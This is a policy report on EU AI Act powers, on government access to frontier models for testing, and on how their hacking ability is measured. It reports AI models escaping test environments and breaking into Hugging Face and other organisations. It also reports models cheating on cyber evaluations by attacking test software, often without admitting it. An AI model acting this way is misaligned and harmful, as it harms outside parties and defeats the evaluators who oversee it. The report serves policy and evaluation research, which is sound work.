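- ignores a request for information, or answers it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
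- refuses access to a model for an evaluation;
- fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93.

Article 92 does not give officials the right to enter a data centre and copy a model. If a company refuses access, the Commission's main recourse is a fine, which takes time to impose.

Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets blacked out. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the file without redactions. The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the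 fine.

The regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a first look suggests an infringement. But it provides for this only before proceedings open, a limit Uuk called arbitrary. Oddly, the Commission could lose this emergency power by opening a formal case against a developer, although it could still request a restriction or recall under Article 93.

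### Models that are not on the EU market

All these powers concern a "general-purpose AI model" and its "provider". The Act's definition of such a model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 92 gives regulators no express power to demand evaluations before deployment, although Benzinga's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face New EU AI Crackdown as Regulators Gain Enforcement Power* (2026) said they could.

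Some arguments suggest that the Commission can act before a model is on the market. Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development, and the duty to notify the Commission about the computing threshold can arise before training ends. The interim measures include preventing a company from making a model available, which would make little sense if the Commission had to wait until the model was on the market. The Commission's case would be strongest for a model that the developer has announced for the EU and is about to release. If the model is experimental and may never be released, the developer could refuse access with a good chance of winning in court.

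A company may also keep a model permanently in-house to do research or write software. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, exempts models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the recital's next sentence, however, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot create a duty that the articles lack. A developer would rely on the exemption and the Commission would rely on the sentence after it, and it is hard to predict who would win.

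The third difficult case is a model released only to selected partners abroad, as Claude Mythos Preview was in April. Under the Act, a company makes a model available when it supplies the model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Supplying a few American companies for use in America does not meet that definition, but supplying a single bank in Frankfurt probably does, because the Act sets no minimum number of customers. It is less clear whether the definition is met when an American partner lets its Dublin office use the model.

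In May 2026 Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco to learn about Mythos and ask Anthropic to make it available in the EU, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The Commission could not yet compel access to any model, so the trip does not show how far the law reaches now. Members of the European Parliament doubted that the rules could deal with such models, as Agence Europe reported in *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Lucilla Sioli, who heads the AI Office, replied that from 2 August the Commission could request information and access for evaluations. Her reply does not establish whether these powers cover a model that nobody in Europe can buy.

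Sometimes a developer's product range makes this easier. If Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 in the EU, the Office can argue that the model underlying both Fable and Mythos 5.1 is on the market and ask for it with the safeguards off, regardless of who is allowed to use Mythos. It therefore matters a great deal which versions are available where, but Cornelißen noted that the Commission declined in September to tell journalists which ones were available in the EU.

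### The first requests

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the Commission an early occasion to use its powers. In July, OpenAI models escaped from their test environment during an internal evaluation of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI made this public and told the AI Office. An Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, as Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies could still decline to answer the Commission's questions at that point.

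The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Under EU competition law, a company can ignore a "simple request" without being fined, but it must not answer falsely. The AI Office seems to be taking a similar approach. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that ignores a second request risks a fine.

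Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but did not name them. Others had received none because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

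For hacking ability, the question about outside evaluators is probably the most useful, because the answers should show what access developers already give to testers they have chosen. If a company has given a contractor a version of its model without safeguards, it would have difficulty convincing the Commission that it can't provide one.

By 9 October the Commission had also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, Constantin wrote, citing Euronews. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. In November the Commission asked the two companies for further information on how many incidents there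 had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk wrote.

### Does the Act cover the break-ins?

The two companies can argue that the Act's exclusion for research and testing before release applies, since both incidents happened during testing. Legal experts made this point in October, and they may well be right about the break-ins themselves. An agent did attack a real company, Hugging Face, and the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody planned these attacks.

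The Commission's side argues instead that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Bloomberg attributed this argument to people familiar with the matter, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises its report. The argument fits the wording of Article 55 on development risks. Virkkunen has insisted that the existing rules are perfectly adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Herbosch argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that the duty to report may not cover future incidents.

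If the escaped model was already on the EU market, or was a version of one that was, the developer already owed the duties in Article 55, and the Commission can ask whether its containment was good enough. If the model was a prototype, the Commission needs a court to accept that the duty to manage development risks begins before release. The Commission's case would be stronger if the same model later went on the market, because the developer would then have to account for its whole development.

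Both incidents came to light before the Commission could impose fines, so a company would surely argue that a fine for earlier conduct is retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that weak security continued after 2 August.

In early December a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. It had therefore not opened an Article 92 evaluation of either company's models. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. An open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others had urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The Commission could fine either company for poor risk assessment based on documents alone. However, it would have to test a model before it could require better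 safeguards against a systemic risk under Article 93.

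## Which governments get a model to test, and when

To test a model, the AI Office needs a copy of it or a connection to it. Britain and the United States have mostly got models by asking the developer. A government with a law like the AI Act can also order the developer to give access. If the developer has published the model's weights, a government can download them.

### Agreement, order or download

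A voluntary agreement can give testers a model before its release, when the developer still has time to strengthen the safeguards or delay the launch. But the developer can end the agreement at any time, and testers who hope to get the next model have a reason not to embarrass the developer over this one.

An order is harder to refuse than a request, because refusal can lead to a fine. It can also specify what kind of access the testers get, which they would otherwise have to negotiate. However, the AI Office must consult the AI Board before an evaluation under Article 92, and its power over models not yet on the EU market is doubtful. It should therefore expect to start testing after customers, and possibly attackers, have started using the model.

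Testers don't need permission to download a published model. They can run it on their own machines, retrain it so that it stops refusing hacking tasks, and repeat a test on the same version a year later. No company or foreign government can take their copy away. Criminals can do the same, so a test that finds a published model dangerous comes too late to keep it from them. Downloading a model would let the AI Office avoid a dispute about access, though the Office would presumably still have to consult the Board before using the results to request safeguards under Article 93.

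The most capable models cannot be downloaded. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A government that tested only models it could download would learn what any attacker can do today, but little about the models that worried officials in 2026.

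A government can also buy access like any other customer, but it then gets the model with the usual customer filters. For a model like Mythos 5.1, it needs the company's approval even to become a customer.

### Britain's early access and its interruption

Britain set up its institute in 2023, and leading developers have let it test their models before release, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. In November 2024 the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that it and its American counterpart had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. Anthropic published UK AISI's tests of the later Claude Opus 5 on simulated networks alongside its own results. When Mythos appeared in spring 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside America to receive it for safety testing, according to tomsmilton's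 blog post *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*.

Outsiders could not easily tell how complete this access was. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access that Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models under test (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Developers may well insist on such discretion, but it also means a company can withhold early access from the institute without the public noticing.

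Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without submitting it to UK AISI, which had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Similar American organisations did get access, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The decision caused concern in the British government and at the institute, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised it with Prime Minister Andy Burnham in the House of Commons, and Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security" (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

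Anthropic said in its launch announcement that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, in the US and abroad, "as quickly as possible". This suggested that the US government had some say over access, but did not show whether it had asked Anthropic to exclude the British.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold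 new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also gave another reason: "Because they're American companies". The first reason makes some sense, because if a new model can find unknown flaws in common software, American agencies would like to repair their own systems before anyone else can look for the same flaws. But Anthropic had already given Mythos 5.1 to selected organisations in the United States, so British government testers were waiting behind private companies.

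The official also said this was US policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI had tested Anthropic's earlier models before release, so either American agencies had tested those models even earlier or the policy was newer than the official implied. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

By 11 October the White House had changed its mind, according to a Telegraph report summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The Telegraph also reported that Narayan, now Britain's AI minister, had lobbied privately and that UK AISI would again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the reversal, according to *US reverses course on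 Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). It was unclear from the reports whether the institute would also get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released almost six weeks earlier.

Anthropic launched two models and OpenAI launched one during the six-week interruption. UK AISI could test those models later, but too late to advise the companies before customers had them.

By the end of the year the institute clearly had good access to OpenAI's models. On 1 December it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes tests that an ordinary customer could not have run, because the cyber safeguards were switched off. It is unclear from the paper's summary whether the tests began before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, so the paper is good evidence of the depth of the institute's access but not of its timing.

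Britain still relies on AI companies' consent to test their models. On 30 November Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He also wants an international agreement under which independent experts can check how developers manage risks. The announcement promised tougher cybersecurity rules for essential services, but no government power to demand a model for testing. After the Hugging Face break-in, a letter published by the UK Parliament asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether it was considering new legal requirements.

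### ENISA's wait for Mythos 5

The EU had less early access than Britain, and its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got Anthropic's strongest models late. Commission officials were already planning to discuss Mythos with the company in May. Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5, to a limited number of approved partners in June. On 10 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier announced that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, as The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported. The first partners had received it three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

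Anthropic was not responsible for all of that delay. On 12 June US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The order was a temporary but legally binding export control directive, and Anthropic could not have given ENISA the model while it was in force.

OpenAI was faster than Anthropic. Regnier said that ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September, so the agency had the model within about a week of that date. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because Mythos 5 was never on general sale, but OpenAI's case shows that an EU body could get an American company's newest model quickly.

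When ENISA was testing Mythos 5, Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1. Regnier's announcement covered only the older model, and Anthropic was then limiting the newer one to American organisations. It had promised to add international partners but had given no date. ENISA's results were therefore a lower estimate of what Anthropic's best available model could do.

ENISA's work is not an evaluation under the AI Act. Only the Commission can open one. Regnier attributed ENISA's access to "constructive engagement with Anthropic", which describes a negotiation rather than a formal decision. ENISA's findings alone cannot justify a request for better safeguards under Article 93.

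Regnier did not give the purpose of the tests, but ENISA's job is to help Europe defend its computer systems. It can use Mythos 5 to learn what attackers may soon be able to do and which kinds of software need repair first, without judging whether Anthropic broke the law.

ENISA could still help with enforcement. If it found that Mythos 5 was far more dangerous than Anthropic had reported, the AI Office could use the finding as grounds for its own investigation of systemic risk, provided the terms of ENISA's access allowed it to share the finding. ENISA would have to consider this carefully, because a company that lends a model for defensive work and then receives a formal demand based on the results will probably be more reluctant to lend the next one.

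By early December, four months into enforcement, the AI Office had not used its power to obtain a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. It could still have had informal access, but the September announcement named only ENISA, the one EU body known to have tested Mythos 5. ENISA had no power to demand the model. The AI Office's staff can use the public versions, with their filters on.

### Who tests first in the United States

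American testing also began with agreements, which the US AI Safety Institute (renamed CAISI in 2025) announced with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. They provided for access to major new models before and after release. Under such agreements CAISI depends on the companies' cooperation, as UK AISI does, but its access to American developers doesn't also depend on a foreign government.

During 2026 the White House became much more involved in deciding who could use new AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen who could use their strongest hacking models, through their Project Glasswing and Daybreak programmes. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies and other bodies got access to the latest models. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, according to a repost of CNBC's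 article, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a shift of power from the technology companies to the government.

A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. That may be formally correct, but a company that has seen the government cut off foreign users by letter will hesitate to refuse an informal request. The University of Surrey raised a similar concern for Britain in an August white paper, described in *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). It argued that Washington had shown it could have powerful models withdrawn from service, which threatened Britain's ability to protect its networks.

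The US government can tell Anthropic which banks may use a model without testing how well the model hacks. The request to keep models from UK AISI was made on the assumption that US agencies would test them first, but the official who explained it to Politico described a policy and cited no law. Meanwhile, Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves.

Members of Congress want to give testing a firmer legal basis. An early discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have written CAISI into law and had its director, chosen by the Secretary of Commerce, oversee evaluations of both American systems and those of competitors, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On 23 July the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, with two more members from each party, introduced part of that plan as the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte's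 office announced. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that this version would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. It also included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

By 4 December Congress had three major proposals before it, which Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law. They differ in how far the government could go:

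- **FRONTIER Act.** Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator could block a dangerous model but would have no general standard that every model must meet.
- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft, which has one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others.

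The MONITOR Act would change the timing of hacking tests the most. A developer would need an answer from the government before launching a model, whereas the AI Office may not get its first detailed results until three weeks after launch. The SAFE AI Act could allow testing even earlier, since evaluators working inside a company could presumably see a model during training. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in early 2027, they would start in the second half of 2028, after many more models had been released.

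How well an approval rule works depends on the agency that applies it. Commenting on a different proposal for mandatory testing, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. An overstretched agency would have to delay models or approve them after a superficial check. The institute also thought government testing could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers.

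Any of these laws could affect Europe in two ways. An American regulator would have its own test results early and could share them with allies. It would also have a formal opportunity to hold a model back from everyone else while testing it.

### Legal power over a foreign developer

Demanding access to Mythos 5.1 on the day it came out would not have helped the AI Office much if the US government had then forbidden Anthropic to comply. This would have been true even if the Office had won the argument that selling Fable 5.1 in the EU put the underlying model on the market.

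A company in that position would almost certainly obey Washington rather than the Commission. Defying the Commission can lead to a large fine, but breaking American export controls can be a crime, and the company's managers, staff and many of its computers are in the United States. The company could also contest the fine, because the Commission must show that the company refused access intentionally or negligently, and an order from its own government is an unusually good excuse. Even if a court upheld the fine, the Office still wouldn't have the model to test.

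The threat of losing European customers is stronger, but carrying it out would also hurt Europe. If the Commission restricted a model because its developer refused a test, European banks and hospitals could no longer use it to find flaws in their own systems, while attackers elsewhere could keep using it or a stolen copy. Officials would probably make that threat only over a model they already had good reason to fear.

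Developers can also act before the Office does, by launching later in Europe or not at all. This would be much more expensive for a general product, because the EU is a large market and competitors would take the sales, than for a specialised hacking model with a few dozen approved users. The Office therefore has the least bargaining power over models like Mythos, unless the developer sells a filtered version of the same model to the public.

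The American security objection, at least as officials stated it in September, is easier to accommodate than it first appears. They wanted US agencies to test first but did not object to allies testing later. UK AISI lost the most from that policy because its work was valuable for examining models before release. The AI Office would normally start at release or later, after US agencies had tested the model. It could also test on the developer's own machines, so that no copy of the weights had to leave the United States.

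That solution would fail under an order like the one of 12 June. Because such an order covers all access by foreign nationals, it would stop a European official from using the model even in the developer's San Francisco office, as well as remotely from Brussels. The EU would then need an agreement with the US government as well as a decision addressed to the company. Both American restrictions in 2026 lasted only weeks or months, which suggests that such agreements are possible, but either would have lasted long enough to ruin a test meant to inform a decision at release.

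Legal power still helps in the ordinary case, where the US government does not object to testing but the developer would prefer to avoid it. Britain can only try to persuade such a developer. The EU can set a deadline and demand the same depth of access from every developer on its market, including those that have never cooperated with a government tester. Its new powers may also have helped ENISA, which got Mythos 5 less than six weeks after they took effect. However, the negotiations had begun months earlier, and the end of the American export restrictions could explain the timing equally well.

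Britain may also be able to help the AI Office directly, since Burnham offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries on 30 November. British testers could show the Office how to design a test or interpret a result, but they might not be able to hand over a model or their unpublished findings, because they too hold these with the developers' consent.

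## How hacking ability is measured

Testers can measure a model's hacking ability by setting it a small puzzle or by having it attack a copy of a real program or a simulated company network. They can also give the model to people and see whether it makes them better hackers. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025), Vanschoren's study for the European Commission's research service, described cybersecurity as "a quite mature field" for such tests, while those for harmful manipulation were still at an early stage. Since then, some of the cyber tests have become too easy for the best models.

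### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag task, testers hide a short string of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system and tell the model to find it. The flag might be in a database behind a login page that mishandles certain input. The model runs commands, reads the output and tries again until it finds the flag or uses up its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt. A program checks the submitted string against the flag, so nobody has to judge the result.

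Testers usually repeat each task, because a model may solve it once and fail the next time. They can report the share of attempts that succeeded, or the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, which *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* calls "Pass@k". If a model solves a task in 30 percent of attempts, it has a 97 percent chance of getting credit for that task under Pass@k with ten attempts.

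UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a suite of 96 narrow tasks at four levels. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security. Apprentice tasks correspond to roughly one to three years of experience, practitioner tasks to three to ten, and expert tasks to more than ten. The suite covers cryptography, attacks on websites and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code.

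In early 2024, models completed just over 10 percent of the apprentice tasks. By December 2025, when UK AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they completed 50 percent. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts at expert tasks. UK AISI gave it five attempts at each task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

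The 73 percent may be based on only a few tasks. To compare models with older ones, UK AISI uses a 70-task version of the suite, which has only eight expert-level tasks. If a model goes from never solving one of those eight to always solving it, its expert-level score rises by 12.5 percentage points. Each task also tests one skill in isolation, so a high score doesn't show that the model can combine these skills in a long attack.

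Scores can overstate a model's hacking ability because solutions to public tasks circulate online. The model may have been trained on them or may look them up during the test. Testers can cut off internet access, but the AI Security Institute has left it on in some tests because real attackers have it.

Models also look for other shortcuts, such as attacking the software that runs the test. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent of attempts for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These are probably underestimates, since the automated monitor that counted the cases may have missed some. Asking the models didn't help much, because they often didn't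 admit what they had done. UK AISI staff therefore read the records of the attempts before publishing capability results, and as far as they know, no successful cheating has inflated the published scores. Reading the records takes time and depends on people recognising tricks that may be new to them, but it also catches software faults that made a model look weaker than it is.

By May 2026 the suite had become almost too easy for the best models. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Each of these tasks would take a human expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth every time once the testers lifted the limit. Testers can no longer use the suite to rank the strongest models, though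 it still shows how far weaker ones lag behind.

### Flaws in real software

A more realistic test gives the model a real program on an isolated machine. Some testers choose a known flaw and ask for a working exploit. They know the task is possible, and they can check the exploit by running it. As with Astra, though, the model may remember the flaw from its training.

Many of these tests give points for partial progress, so a score can make an attack look more successful than it was. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, which is built on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. But Kimi K3 didn't take control of the program in any of the 41 tasks. It earned its points on earlier steps, such as making the program crash. The leading models took full control in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.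 An official who wants to know whether a model can write a finished exploit therefore needs the number of completed attacks. OpenAI reported 100 percent for GPT-6 Astra, counting the best of five attempts, so ExploitBench is also nearly too easy to be useful for testing the strongest models.

Other testers ask the model to find the flaws itself. Irregular's FrontierCyber test uses real, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no prescribed route, according to its paper *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The model has to reach a goal that the testers can verify. A success is strong evidence of hacking ability, because the same attack would probably work against other people running that product in the same configuration. A failure is harder to interpret, since the model may be weak or the product may contain no flaw that anyone could exploit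 in the time allowed.

The result also depends on what the testers tell the model. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. At the hardest setting, a system received only the application's address and had to find its hidden pages. GPT-5.5, working through OpenAI's coding tool Codex, found and exploited 16.1 percent of the flaws at this setting and 33 percent when given more concrete hints. The systems also found real flaws that were not on the researchers' list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a program for generating images. A score that counts only listed flaws leaves out these discoveries, even though an attacker could use them.

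A model's measured ability also depends on whether it can use a running copy of the software. The security firm XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42 percent fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, or 55 percent fewer when it could also read the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Taking away the running system hurt its performance more than taking away the code, even when the flaw was purely in the code. Testers who provide only source code may therefore underestimate what a model could do if it could practise on a running copy.

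### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network. The model usually starts with access to one point in the network and must reach a goal, such as control of the whole network. To get there, it has to find other machines, steal passwords, gain higher privileges and remember what it has already tried. Testers divide the route into steps and record how many the model completes, so they can see how far it got even when it fails.

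UK AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to take over the network. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to take it over, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later saved version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10.

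By July, complete takeovers were no longer rare. UK AISI and CAISI reported that four publicly released closed models had succeeded, but did not name them. The best two succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, whose developer was about to publish its weights, succeeded in 1 of 10. Each attempt in the table had a limit of 100 million tokens.

| Model | Complete takeovers of The Last Ones | Average progress, out of 32 steps |
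|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| GLM-5.2 | None reported | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Best closed models by July 2026 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

The other established range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. The later version was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. At that point Cooling Tower could still distinguish between strong models, but The Last Ones was becoming less able to, because the leading models completed 28.5 of its 32 steps on average.

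Success on these ranges shows that a model can take over a small, poorly protected network once someone has given it access. The ranges have no defenders or active security software, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. Their designers also made sure that a route to the goal existed. For these reasons, the AI Security Institute would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. This is a problem for the AI Office because a developer may set its danger threshold at the ability to attack such systems.

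Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai added antivirus software and honeypots to their own ranges, which together contain 156 internal machines. Honeypots are decoy machines that legitimate users have no reason to access. GPT-5.5 completed 31.7 percent of the tasks that began inside a network, or 46.3 percent with hints. The AI systems sometimes disguised their malicious code well enough to get past a machine's defences, but they also triggered honeypots and left signs that a security team could have noticed. The same system's results varied considerably between runs.

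UK AISI is also adding active defences to its ranges, which will make the tests harder but also make scores harder to compare. A model's score against human defenders will depend on how skilled and alert they are. Using programs as defenders would let testers repeat the conditions exactly, but models may learn how the programs behave.

### People with and without AI help

The tests described so far leave out the human attacker, but the Code of Practice also covers the help that models give to less skilled people. An uplift study measures this help directly. Researchers give two groups of volunteers the same tasks, let only one group use AI, and compare their success rates. If 40 percent succeed with AI and 25 percent without it, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

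The research institute RAND ran such a study with people at several skill levels and models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports mostly statistically insignificant uplift across three complete attack chains. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Such tasks are too hard to measure uplift, because a tool could improve people's performance without improving it enough for them to succeed.

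This result was soon outdated. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands by itself, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers gave it simple instructions without any real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck. The volunteers had up to eight hours and used chatbots, which could only advise them.

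Sperisen and colleagues concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. That is plausible, but they did not test it with a new group of novices, who may use the tool badly. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that many teams planned to work alongside the AI but handed it whole tasks once under pressure. Experts wrote detailed instructions and often benefited, while novices wrote poor ones that led to errors.

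An uplift study most closely matches the Code's concern about beginners, but it needs many volunteers and takes months. Testing the agent alone is faster. Because the agent now does most of the hacking, officials can probably learn more from these tests about what a beginner could do than about what a professional could. Professionals may combine a model with their own skills to do things neither could do alone, and agent-only tests don't measure that.

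### Scores and token budgets

A token is a piece of text, often part of a word. The token budget in these tests usually includes the model's own reasoning. Because a model rereads much of its earlier work before each new command, it can use millions of tokens in a single attempt.

Before late 2025, a larger token budget rarely changed the result because models tended to get stuck early. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with Irregular, found that newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Each doubling of the budget raised their success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8 percent of the institute's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

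UK AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed in 5 percent of attempts with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds roughly 5.4 percentage points. If the trend continued, the model would succeed in about 35 percent of attempts with 100 million tokens and 41 percent with 200 million. A developer whose danger threshold was 25 percent could put this model above or below it only by changing the token budget.

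McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for the point at which more tokens stop helping. For each model, they plotted the share of attempts that had succeeded against the number of tokens used. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million.

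The other two had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed unable to get any further, while the later version of Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. A flat curve alone therefore doesn't show that a model is weak. The curve also reflects only one way of running the test, and it might rise again with better tools.

A low token budget reduces scores most on long tasks. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the number of tokens a model needs grows almost in proportion to the time a human would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work may take billions. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a developer that stopped its tests at 10 million would have recorded only failures on it.

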